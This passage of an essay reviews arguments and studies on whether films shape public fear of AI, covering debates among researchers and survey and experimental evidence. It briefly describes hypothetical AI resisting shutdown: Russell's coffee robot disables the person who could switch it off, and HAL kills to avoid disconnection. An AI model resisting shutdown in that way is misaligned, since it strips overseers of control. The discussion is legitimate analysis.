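Most of the industry's reassurances were about whether machines would become conscious or turn against people. Ng said that he saw no path for today's software to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to didn't think AI was on the way to consciousness. Sherman quotes Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on us. At a conference in California, McKinsey interviewed Adam Coates, who ran a Baidu laboratory, and Gary Bradski, the chief technology officer of Arraiy. Coates called talk of sentient machines a distraction. Bradski said that neural networks recognise patterns and don't wake up one day and decide to invent a new game.

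Those are good answers to *2001* and *Terminator 2*, in which a computer becomes conscious and defends itself. But they don't address Bostrom's paperclip maker, which isn't evil and may not be conscious.

LeCun made a more careful argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for *Scientific American*'s website in September 2019. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They said people want power because they descend from social apes whose rank affected how many offspring they had. Nobody has to give a machine that drive, and without it a machine would have no reason to take over.

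Russell answered LeCun on Facebook that October with a version of the coffee robot. In this version, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the best strategy for fetching coffee includes pressing it, however unlikely the person is to interfere. This argument doesn't depend on evolution. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine wouldn't be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards.

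By this point the argument had moved from whether machines have instincts to how easily people would choose a good objective or correct a bad one. LeCun had in effect accepted that a badly chosen objective could make a machine dangerous, but he expected engineers to add safeguards and improve them over time, as they do with other machines. Russell expected them to leave out something important, and feared that a capable machine would resist the correction. The coffee robot shows that a machine can disable a person without any drive to dominate, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is a toy example with the mistake built in.

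*Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece in the London newspaper City AM, missed this distinction. It opens with HAL, attributes to Bostrom the view that intelligent machines will be hostile to us, and dismisses the paperclip maker as a scenario straight out of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". But the enchanted broom in that poem isn't hostile. It keeps fetching water as it was told because the apprentice doesn't know the word to stop it. That is roughly Bostrom's point, and the "only does what it is told" argument leaves it out. The writer also asks why any creation would want to destroy its creator and claims that no known myth has one that does, though Zeus, who overthrew his father, would be an exception.

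### "It is only a film"

Before he went to Stockholm, Schmidt had mocked films in which computers enslave the human race. He thought they were "pure applesauce," in the words of Roberts (2016), who reported his view in March of that year in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*.

A month earlier the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, had told officials not to take their ideas from such films. ITIF's *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* is a short, joking post for the 2016 Academy Awards that nominates films such as *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Ex Machina* for a new prize. Its serious argument is that officials who fixate on doomsday films could adopt rules that slow innovation and make it harder to fund AI research.

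ITIF's only example of a film influencing an official is about asteroids, not AI. At a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, a senator cited *Armageddon*, in which a team blows up an asteroid, and an expert witness explained that the film got the response wrong. In this case, the hearing worked as intended. Asteroids are also a real danger, and governments look for them despite Hollywood's silly films.

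The post links the scientists' warnings to more than 200 years of popular "paranoia about evil machines" but does not answer their arguments. It also breaks its own rule by praising *Star Wars* for showing AI as a useful tool, which is how it says people should see AI.

The four scientists in The Independent had anticipated this objection. They began with *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas, and said that such films made it tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They added that events might play out differently from the film. They based their argument on I. J. Good's 1965 article, in which machines design ever better machines, and on the claim that no physical law prevents a computer from outperforming a brain. Both ideas might be mistaken, but neither depends on the film.

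### Zuckerberg and Musk in 2017

The quarrel became personal in July 2017. On the 15th, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. This example illustrated his worry poorly, because the kind of machine he had described at MIT would hardly need to walk down a street to be dangerous.

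Eight days later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered a question about Musk's warnings in a live video. He said that he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would diagnose diseases and prevent car accidents, and that people who wanted to slow it down would delay those benefits. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this, and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

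Zuckerberg had a point about delay, since car accidents kill more than a million people a year. But he was talking about systems that drive cars and read scans, while Musk was talking about machines that nobody had built. Someone could want those systems and still fear the machines Musk described. Musk gave no argument in his reply, and the exchange is probably famous because both men were billionaires and were rude to each other.

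### The Future of Life Institute and the Terminator

Those who tried to reassure the public often blamed films for its fear. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told Popular Science that researchers had an obligation to teach people "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Bengio complained in the same article about fear-mongering, which he thought might put off students and investors or even provoke attacks on researchers. He later changed his mind about the danger.

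People who warned of the danger disliked the films too. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled that in the institute's early days every article on its work "had a Terminator in it". She said that people tend to imagine a powerful AI as a scheming character, although real systems have no malevolence or human intentions. Ng had said almost the same to reassure people, but Javorsky thought the danger was real and the Terminator a misleading picture of it. The Terminator probably also made the danger easier to laugh at, though she didn't say so. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about *The Matrix*.

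The institute responded by supporting new fiction. It ran a competition in which teams invented futures with friendly AI, and it helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for television scripts that show fair uses of AI. The winning script is about a murder in a town where AI serves all the residents equally. In another entry, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet and the land has recovered.

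Javorsky reasonably argues that people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined. But these stories, such as one about a town with a helpful AI, only give viewers a more pleasant picture and don't correct the mistake she describes. A viewer who has learned from *The Terminator* that a dangerous machine must be malevolent would need a story about a machine that does harm without malice.

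### Did the warnings themselves cause the fear?

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman of the University of São Paulo proposed a rival explanation, that people got the fear from experts. They started from a theory called the social amplification of risk, which holds that most people learn about most dangers from others. The press, institutions and well-known individuals can strengthen or weaken the message as they pass it on, so perceived risk can rise even when there has been no accident.

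Neri and Cozman collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to link AI with risk in significant numbers, and which kinds of risk they meant. They found that people mostly linked AI with existential risk, and that this became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced this rise to experts who had taken a public position, not to any actual disaster.

Films don't easily explain the sudden rise in late 2014, because people had already known HAL for 46 years and the Terminator for 30. *Transcendence* was new, but it came out in April, about six months too early. Musk's "demon" remark in October and Hawking's BBC interview in December fit the timing much better.

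The films may help explain why these warnings spread when many other scientists' warnings don't. Musk discussed HAL at MIT, and newspapers printed pictures of the Terminator beside the institute's warnings, so many readers encountered the experts and the films together. Neri's later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, describes films, television and comics as converging with the lectures of Hawking and Musk. A study of tweets can't separate the influence of the fiction from that of the lectures. "Expert" is also an imprecise word for Hawking, who was a physicist, and Musk, who ran companies. People may have listened to them because they were famous.

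Tweets are also a poor measure of belief, since someone can share a headline about killer robots because it is funny. *Tweeting AI* (2018) found that tweets about AI were more positive overall than typical tweets, and that laypeople were more positive than experts. Existential risk could therefore dominate discussion of AI's dangers even if most of what people said about AI was positive.

YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% of Americans thought AI probably would lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking had said it could, and 50% thought it probably wouldn't. Among people under 30, 38% thought it probably would, compared with 17% of those over 65. The older group were at least teenagers when *2001* came out, so if the film left them with a lasting fear, it didn't show in this poll. There is no way to tell from these results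 how many people Hawking had persuaded without an earlier poll using the same question.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides some more direct evidence that a talk by experts can change people's estimates. It reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on AI and extinction, which included a conversation with both sides represented. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, and answers given just after a talk can't show whether the change lasts.

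Coates had called worry about sentient machines a distraction, and critics often say the warnings draw attention away from present problems such as job losses. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments that tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who had read dramatic warnings about AI remained very concerned about its current harms and worried more about job losses and discrimination than about the end of humanity.

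## Experiments since 2015 on what people believe after a story or film

The Future of Life Institute backed television scripts about fair uses of AI in the hope that stories change what people think of real machines. According to Scientific American, a growing number of computer scientists share that hope. People who blame *The Terminator* for the public's fear also assume that stories have this effect. Researchers can test it by choosing at random who gets the story, but very few have done so with stories about robots or AI. Three experiments from 2015 to 2018 dealt with autonomous weapons, a household robot and an odd-looking android. Fiction did not clearly make the average participant more afraid in any of them.

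### Naming films before asking about weapons

Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that stories about rogue machines are a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence decisions about how AI should work. Young and Carpenter replied in Good Authority with the results of their experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They wanted to know whether popular culture was behind Americans' dislike of autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 55% of Americans opposed the weapons, and defenders of the technology accused campaigners of scaring the public with talk of "killer robots".

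Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. All the questions were in a single questionnaire, so the researchers measured any effect within minutes.

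Neither the label nor the film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that people supported a ban campaign just as much when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when she gave it a duller description.

With 500 people in each half of the sample and opposition at around 55%, chance alone could produce a gap of six percentage points between the halves, so a result that isn't significant doesn't exclude a small effect. The experiment makes it unlikely that a reminder of some films turns a large part of the public against the weapons, but a reminder might still change the minds of three people in a hundred.

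People who said they had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. The link could be entirely a selection effect, because nobody had assigned them to watch those films, and people who already distrusted military technology may have enjoyed them more.

The heaviest viewers were also the only people who reacted to the order of the questions. Here the experiment does offer evidence of cause, because the order was randomly assigned, but the evidence is weak because there were so few of these viewers. If they made up a tenth of the sample, or 50 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of almost 20 points in a simple comparison. The researchers would therefore notice only a very large effect, or a smaller one that chance had exaggerated. The reminder was probably also stronger for these people, because they had seen more of the listed films and so had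 more to remember.

Young and Carpenter write that science fiction has a strong effect on fans and no measurable effect on everybody else. They think Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. They note that when people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

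There is good evidence that the campaigners' language isn't responsible for the opposition, but the films' influence is harder to rule out. Nearly everyone in both halves of the sample must have known the Terminator already, so the film questions could only remind people of it, and the experiment had no group that had never heard of killer robots. People are also bad at identifying where their fears come from. Someone who objects that machines make mistakes is giving a tactical reason, but may have got it from *WarGames*.

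Other factors do affect opinion about these weapons. Calling them necessary raised support in Horowitz's experiment, and a later one, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone they thought the weapons were compared with weapons that people operate. Both results suggest that many opponents had practical objections, which is roughly what Young and Carpenter concluded from the written answers.

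### A full-length film about a helpful robot

Asking people about films is a poor substitute for showing them one. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to watch one of two films from the summer of 2012. Nine students dropped out or already knew one of the films, which left 56, of whom 41 were women. The average age was 21.

In *Robot and Frank*, a robot looks after an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory, and the two become friends. Unlike HAL in *2001*, which kills to avoid being disconnected, Frank's robot urges him to wipe its memory. The control group watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists investigate a man who says he has built a time machine. The films had similar lengths and IMDb ratings, and the students found them equally absorbing. Both are science fiction, so any difference between the groups should come from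 the robot rather than the genre.

Afterwards the students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven of these measured how clear an idea they had of service robots for the elderly. Seven others measured how willing they would be to use such a robot, for instance to care for a relative. About 16 days later the students answered the same questions online.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored on average a full point higher on clarity, equivalent to moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on all seven statements. After 16 days the difference was still 0.97 points. The students may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make the effect look more durable than it was, but most of them almost certainly still remembered the film.

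The film mostly changed the students' knowledge of simple things. One of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot does chores for an elderly man. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a documentary might have had the same effect.

The robot film raised willingness to use a robot by only 0.16 of a point, equivalent to about one step on one of the seven statements, and by 0.12 after the delay. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The study was too small to settle the question, since the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a decrease of a third of a point to an increase of two thirds. An effect would have had to be about 0.7 of a point for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

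The abstract sounds more positive, because it stresses an indirect effect. A clearer idea of robots went with a stronger feeling that robots fitted the student's own values, and that feeling went with more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three links gives the estimate:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, and some of the questions overlap. For example, someone who agrees that using robots to support the elderly "is in line with my principles" is likely to say she would accept a free robot for her grandmother, whatever film she has seen.

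If the indirect effect was real, other routes in the model must have nearly cancelled it. The total effect was 0.16 and the film's direct effect was 0.03, so those routes must have lowered willingness by about 0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a new technology can also put people off it. That is plausible, though a number this small in a study of 56 people may be noise. If they are right, a sympathetic film could make a machine both easier to understand and less welcome.

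The researchers also warn that another film might have produced different results, especially one that shows a new technology as the dangerous product of human hubris. Most of the films people blame for the fear of AI do this. A far-fetched setting may also weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from a more ordinary one. Green and Brock had found that labelling a text as fiction generally made no difference, so a fantastic setting may distance a story from real life more than the label does.

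### A short story before meeting an android

The most direct evidence that fiction can calm people comes from *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015). In the experiment, 75 people met the Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for arms and legs. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story about the robot, others read a leaflet about it with no plot, and the rest read nothing. Those who had read the story found the Telenoid significantly less eerie than either of the other groups did and, according to OnFiction (2015), more appealing.

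The leaflet makes this a better test of storytelling's effect than the film experiment. If people had relaxed only because they knew what to expect, the leaflet should have helped about as much as the story.

Mara and Appel started from the "uncanny valley", an idea the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori thought people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robot is nearly human but visibly wrong, when people find it creepy. As the robot gets closer still to a perfect likeness, they warm to it again. The people who had read the story saw the Telenoid as more humanlike, and the researchers think this is why it seemed less eerie to them. On Mori's curve, this explanation works only if the robot is already past the creepiest point. A story that made a less humanlike robot seem more human could make it eerier.

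With about 25 people in each group, a difference normally has to exceed half a standard deviation to count as significant. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, and the story's true effect may have been smaller than the measured one. The ratings also concern a single meeting, so they can't show whether those people felt any easier about robots a month later.

These two experiments show that some science fiction does not make people afraid of machines, which counts against the general claim that it does. They don't show that science fiction is soothing in general, because neither compared a friendly story with a menacing one. Readers might have kept further away from the Telenoid if they had first met it in a story about an android that strangles its owner.

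The paper *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which popular dystopian stories increased support for radical and violent political action, according to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*. The stories changed people's judgment about what may be done to an unjust government, and a reader can make that judgment without thinking such a government any more likely. A film like *The Terminator* might similarly persuade viewers that people would be right to smash a dangerous machine, without changing their estimate of the danger.

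A story about the end of the world may produce something other than fear. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes two experiments with nearly 1,000 people in total, who read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. In one experiment, the science fiction story was about people fleeing an asteroid. The researchers asked whether such stories inspire awe and whether awe makes readers identify with humanity as a whole. Awe is easy to mistake for fear in a questionnaire, as Lee's 1963 survey showed with its statements about awesome and frightening machines.

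### How much a disaster film changed views on climate

Climate researchers have studied the frightening blockbuster *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) much more closely than anyone has studied a film about AI. In the film, a sudden change in ocean currents brings on a new ice age. Like many AI films, it takes a danger that scientists worry about and makes it faster and more spectacular. Several research teams were ready to study its effect on viewers when it opened.

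Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans a week before the film's release and about three weeks after it, including extra viewers of the film in the second survey. The State of SIE reports that in his main comparison, 83% of those who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who hadn't, with statistical controls for other differences between the groups. If the film caused the whole gap, about one viewer in nine became concerned because of it.

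The film probably didn't cause the whole gap. Leiserowitz didn't assign people to see it, and those who already cared about the climate had more reason to go. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that a researcher has measured.

Andrew Balmford and his colleagues at Cambridge reduced this problem by questioning some cinemagoers on the way in and others on the way out, so that everyone in the study had chosen to see the film. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that people who had just seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science correctly. Because the money was imaginary, people could be generous without giving anything up. The study is still relevant to arguments about whether *The Terminator* is good or bad for AI safety, because a film can make people care more about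 a danger while giving them a worse idea of what the danger is.

A British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?*, also found viewers significantly more concerned about climate change, "at least in the short term". Its 300 respondents filled in a two-part questionnaire at screenings in Norwich, and some joined discussion groups a month later. Leiserowitz's second survey took place slightly less than a month after the premiere. These studies therefore follow the effect only for weeks, while blaming *2001* for today's fears assumes an effect that lasts more than fifty years.

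The gap between 83% and 72% corresponds to a correlation of about .13, well below the average of .21 across communication research, even though this was a big film about a frightening subject. Selection may also have inflated the figure. A randomised experiment would need about 450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Appel and colleagues had 56 and Mara and Appel had 75, so both experiments would probably have missed it.

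National opinion is harder still to move, because even a hit like *The Day After Tomorrow* reaches only part of the public. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, released two years later, openly tried to persuade viewers. In a Gallup poll taken after its release, 61% of Americans blamed human activities for rising temperatures and 35% blamed natural causes, nearly the same as in 2003. Gallup suggested that the change in opinion since March 2005 might be better evidence of Gore's influence. But Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August of that year, and pollsters can't easily separate the film's effect from the hurricane's.

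### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

No experiment published between 2024 and October 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to an AI film or story and then measured how dangerous they think advanced AI is. This is surprising because people argued about AI so much in those years and often mentioned films. Bode et al. (2024) wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that relatively little is known about whether stories about AI influence public opinion, and that research on opinion about AI weapons has mostly studied single countries, usually Western ones.

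The nearest attempt with films is a 2024 survey of 128 engineering students by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini. The students answered questions after watching science fiction films and reading an article about people working with robots. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic, and about half expected life alongside superintelligent machines to make society more anxious. These questions are more relevant than those in the other studies, but Kumar and Rukmini had no control group and did not report what the students had thought beforehand. Students who had seen no film might have given the same answers.

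Other experiments have used random assignment and asked about advanced AI, but with non-fiction, as in the University of Zurich experiments on warnings of extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a computer randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages to read. One came from Stuart Russell, one from Bill Joy's warning of 2000, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the researchers chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

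Aschenbrenner's passage is the closest of these to a story. Comparing it with Russell's could suggest whether a vivid scenario sways experts more than an argument does, but the two also differ in author, reputation and content. Isolating the effect of storytelling would require presenting the same claims once as a story and once as an essay, much as Mara and Appel did with their leaflet. Experts are also an unusual audience, since many had made up their minds about Russell's argument years before.

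*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design that would be easy to adapt to fiction. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of texts about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, and then answered again. Only some packets described the systems in human terms. An additional "Doomsday" group read articles about severe, large-scale risks to society. Replacing those articles with a short story about a computer that resists its operators would produce much of the missing experiment. People who answer the same questions twice in one sitting may guess what the researcher hopes to find, so it would be better to wait some weeks before asking again.

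In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest why such experiments are scarce. They want researchers to simulate future technologies and measure how people react, but they suspect that many avoid this work because its validity is easy to attack. What people say about a machine that doesn't exist yet may not reliably predict what they would do if it did. Rahwan and his colleagues recommend limiting which technologies researchers study this way and using more immersive methods.

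The worry applies less to studies of films and fear. A researcher who wants to predict how people would behave around a superintelligence has to simulate one, but people already have beliefs about AI risk, and an ordinary questionnaire can measure whether a film has changed them.

The experiment might still show a smaller effect today than it would have in 2015. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people imagine how a remote policy problem could affect them personally. People's attitudes differed more when the problem felt closer, and this relationship was about one and a half times as strong for satellites as for science funding. The researchers suggest that opinions about science funding were already more settled. The news had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellites in the previous two years, and ideology explained more of people's views on it.

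Two topics are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers say only that their evidence is consistent with it. If they are right, a film should have the most influence on people who haven't yet formed an opinion. In 1968, most of the audience of *2001* probably hadn't formed one about conscious computers. By 2026, most adults had heard a great deal about AI from the news and many had used it at work, so a single film had more to compete with.

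### From eerie robots to superintelligence

Films might make people fear superintelligence even though the experiments have not shown it, because the experiments measured other things, such as how eerie a robot seems. Someone can find the Telenoid creepy and know that it is harmless, or find a chatbot charming and expect its successors to kill everybody. Eeriness is a feeling about a particular machine in the room. A person can fear superintelligence without having met a robot, because that fear is a belief about machines that don't exist yet.

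Willingness to use a care robot has little to do with fear of superintelligence. It depends on what the robot costs, whether it might drop the patient, and whether the patient would prefer a nurse. Opposition to autonomous weapons is at least partly about control, because people object to letting a machine decide whom to kill. But people can also object to a weapon because it isn't intelligent enough. Better software would ease that worry, but it would increase the fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

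Participants in the three robot and weapons experiments were not asked whether machines will outperform people at nearly everything, whether people could still switch them off, or how likely a catastrophe is. Young and Carpenter asked about films without showing one, and Appel and colleagues showed one in which the robot is kind. Repeating Appel's experiment with *The Terminator* and those questions would come much closer to testing the popular claim, but a researcher would need to find about 450 people who haven't seen the film.

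## Surveys since 2016 that link science fiction viewing with views of AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The figure probably comes from CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016). Because so few people have seen none of these films, most researchers ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI, then look for a correlation. This gives them hundreds or thousands of answers instead of dozens, but they don't randomly assign who watches what.

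### Almost everyone has seen the films

Blumberg Capital, a venture-capital firm, reported in 2019 that 58% of consumers got their information about AI from films, television or social media. The figure is a poor guide to how many people learned about AI from fiction, because it also counts those who saw a news bulletin or read a friend's post. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, separated these sources in a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, about as many as named television reports (42%) or social media (45%). Only 13% named their own use of products containing AI.

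An effect is harder to find when most people have seen the films. In a poll of 1,000 people with the CBS proportions, only 190 would have seen none of them, and chance alone could put their answers eight percentage points away from everyone else's. They would also be unusual, because somebody who has missed all those films probably watches few films of any kind.

Researchers can work around the shortage of non-viewers by comparing heavy viewers with light viewers, but they may then miss the effect altogether. Suppose that the first killer-robot film people see makes one in ten of them afraid of AI for life, and that later films have no effect. Films would then have frightened about 8% of the population, yet fans who had seen twenty would be no more afraid than people who had seen one. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose similarly wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies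 would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

### Science fiction fans and a selection effect

In March 2020 researchers at the University of Delaware found, in a national survey of about 1,900 Americans, that 67% of those who often watched science fiction supported doing more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if science fiction made people hostile to AI.

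It would be just as hasty to conclude that the films had won people over. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, half the people are enthusiastic about technology in general. Sixty per cent of the enthusiasts watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20% of the others. Films influence no one in this example, so support for AI is 74% among the enthusiasts and 46% among the others, whatever they watch.

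| Invented example | Enthusiasts | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a lot of science fiction | 222 of 300 support AI | 46 of 100 | 268 of 400 (67%) |
| Watch little or none | 148 of 200 support AI | 184 of 400 | 332 of 600 (55%) |

The viewers are 12 points more favourable, the same gap as in Delaware, only because more of them were already enthusiasts. There is no gap within each column.

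Selection can also hide a real influence. Suppose the films turn 20 of the 400 heavy viewers against AI. Their support falls from 67% to 62%, which is still well above 55%, so a pollster would report that watching science fiction goes with support for AI, even though the films had reduced that support. A correlation in either direction is therefore possible whether films frighten people, reassure them or have no effect.

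The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike in other ways, as the columns of the table do. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did this with the Delaware survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They combined answers to three questions, on whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether, into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). They then adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religious attendance, total television viewing, reliance on technology, deference to scientists, and how often people followed technology news or talked about technology.

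After these adjustments, each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 of a point more support, which was not statistically significant. The four possible answers ranged from "less often" than a few times a month to "nearly every day", so the estimated difference between the least and most frequent viewers was 0.12 of a point. Most of the raw gap seems to have come from other differences between fans and everyone else. However, the adjustments may slightly understate the influence of films. If a film leads someone to read about technology, and the reading makes them keener on AI, adjusting for the reading removes part of the film's influence.

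### The same people six months later

Brewer and colleagues had a better test than most because they surveyed 1,205 of the same people again between 21 September and 2 October 2020, so they could check whether fans' views had changed more than other people's since March. Fans' views had not changed more. Among people who had given similar answers in the first survey, each step up in viewing predicted a difference of 0.02 points in the second. Allowing for sampling error, the difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers was between about −0.1 and +0.25 points.

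Brewer and colleagues tested whether another six months of the same viewing habits changes people's views of AI, and on average it seems not to. Their result rules out a large average shift over that period, but the popular claim is about decades. A man of fifty who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen would already have been afraid at the first interview, and the method treats that fear as his starting point.

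The average conceals some variation. Viewing went with growing support among people who followed technology news, and with falling support among people who often talked about technology. Using the coefficients in the paper, with each habit scored from 0 to 3, one more step of science fiction viewing went with a change in support of

0.02 + 0.06 × (following technology news) − 0.09 × (talking about technology)

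For someone with average habits, this comes to about 0.01, or practically nothing. The paper reports a much bigger gap among people who followed technology news nearly every day, with predicted scores of 2.89 for the heaviest science fiction viewers and 2.30 for the lightest. Among the heaviest viewers, the predicted score was 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology and 1.77 for those who talked about it almost daily.

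These gaps match the formula only when the other habit is at its lowest. The first applies to people who read about technology every day but hardly ever mention it, and the second to fans who talk about it constantly but don't follow the news. There can't be many of either. For somebody who does both every day, going from the least science fiction to the most lowers support by about 0.2 of a point. All three interactions together explained less than 1% of the differences between people, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overinterpreting them.

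The researchers suggest that fans who followed news about AI, which was mostly favourable, could dismiss the menacing machines as exaggerated, whereas frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones. This fits an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people supported AI least when they saw a warning about it together with pictures such as Skynet. But the panel survey didn't record which films people watched or what they said about them, so it couldn't distinguish a devoted *Star Trek* viewer from someone who watched *The Terminator* every week.

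### What comes to mind first

In March 2020 Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. The question is useful because it doesn't mention films. Eleven per cent gave an answer from science fiction. Of 1,936 people, 35 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet and 10 mentioned HAL or *2001*.

Another 13% gave what the researchers call a "Pandora's box" answer, about technology with frightening or uncontrollable effects. Only 56 of them, or 3% of the full sample, mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over. The others had concerns such as surveillance and lost jobs, or just said that AI was scary.

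Heavy viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film. They were no more likely than other people to give a Pandora's box answer, and the estimate was slightly lower for them. People who named a film were no less supportive of AI than people who didn't. This is some of the best survey evidence against the popular claim that films cause fear of AI, since a fan whose fear came from the films ought to mention either the fear or the films.

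Most people wrote only a word or two. The most common answer, given by 554 people, was "robots". Some of them were probably picturing a robot vacuum cleaner and others the Terminator, but the answers were too short to tell which.

### Support for stranger technologies

Science fiction viewing is more strongly associated with support for technologies that exist only in fiction. Brewer and Cuddy (2025), in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 Americans in February 2024 about copying human minds into computers and about terraforming, or making other planets habitable. Most people know both technologies mainly from stories, much as they knew superintelligence until recently, though neither is AI.

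Science fiction viewing correlated with support for mind uploading (.39) and terraforming (.30) before any adjustment. After adjustment for age, sex, politics, science news and other factors, each step up in viewing was still associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale. That amounts to a difference of almost a full point between people who seldom watched science fiction and people who watched it nearly every day.

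Screen versions of mind uploading are often horrible. In one episode of the series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds as slaves, and in another, somebody repeatedly electrocutes one. Such scenes may not make viewers want to ban the technology. Brewer and Cuddy cite the historian of science David Kirby, who argues that even a frightening film can make a new technology exciting by showing it at work. His example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that increased interest in virtual reality.

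Viewing was much less closely related to what people expected to happen. Its correlation with the belief that people are likely to develop mind uploading was .17, and after adjustment Brewer and Cuddy could not distinguish the relationship from zero. People can love science fiction without expecting what it depicts to happen. Perceived AI risk is partly a belief about what will happen.

Brewer and Cuddy also measured narrative transportation by asking people how immersed they felt in science fiction. More immersed viewers were more likely to support terraforming and to expect both technologies. But the researchers asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month, and scored everyone else as zero. The immersion score is therefore partly another measure of viewing, which makes it hard to say that immersion explains the effects of viewing.

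The causation might also run the other way. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge this, but doubt that many people feel strongly enough about mind uploading to choose their films by it. They are probably right, but a general taste for big ideas about the future could still produce a selection effect, by leading someone both to watch *The Expanse*, a series in which people are terraforming Mars, and to support terraforming Mars. Following science news, which predicted support and expectation for both technologies, may partly reflect the same taste.

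Other surveys that Brewer and Cuddy cite found that science fiction viewers were more favourable to therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. The clearest exception is Young and Carpenter's survey, in which heavy viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The difference may lie in the questions, since a person who is keen on technology can support gene editing and space probes but still oppose weapons that choose their own targets.

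### Believing that the films are realistic

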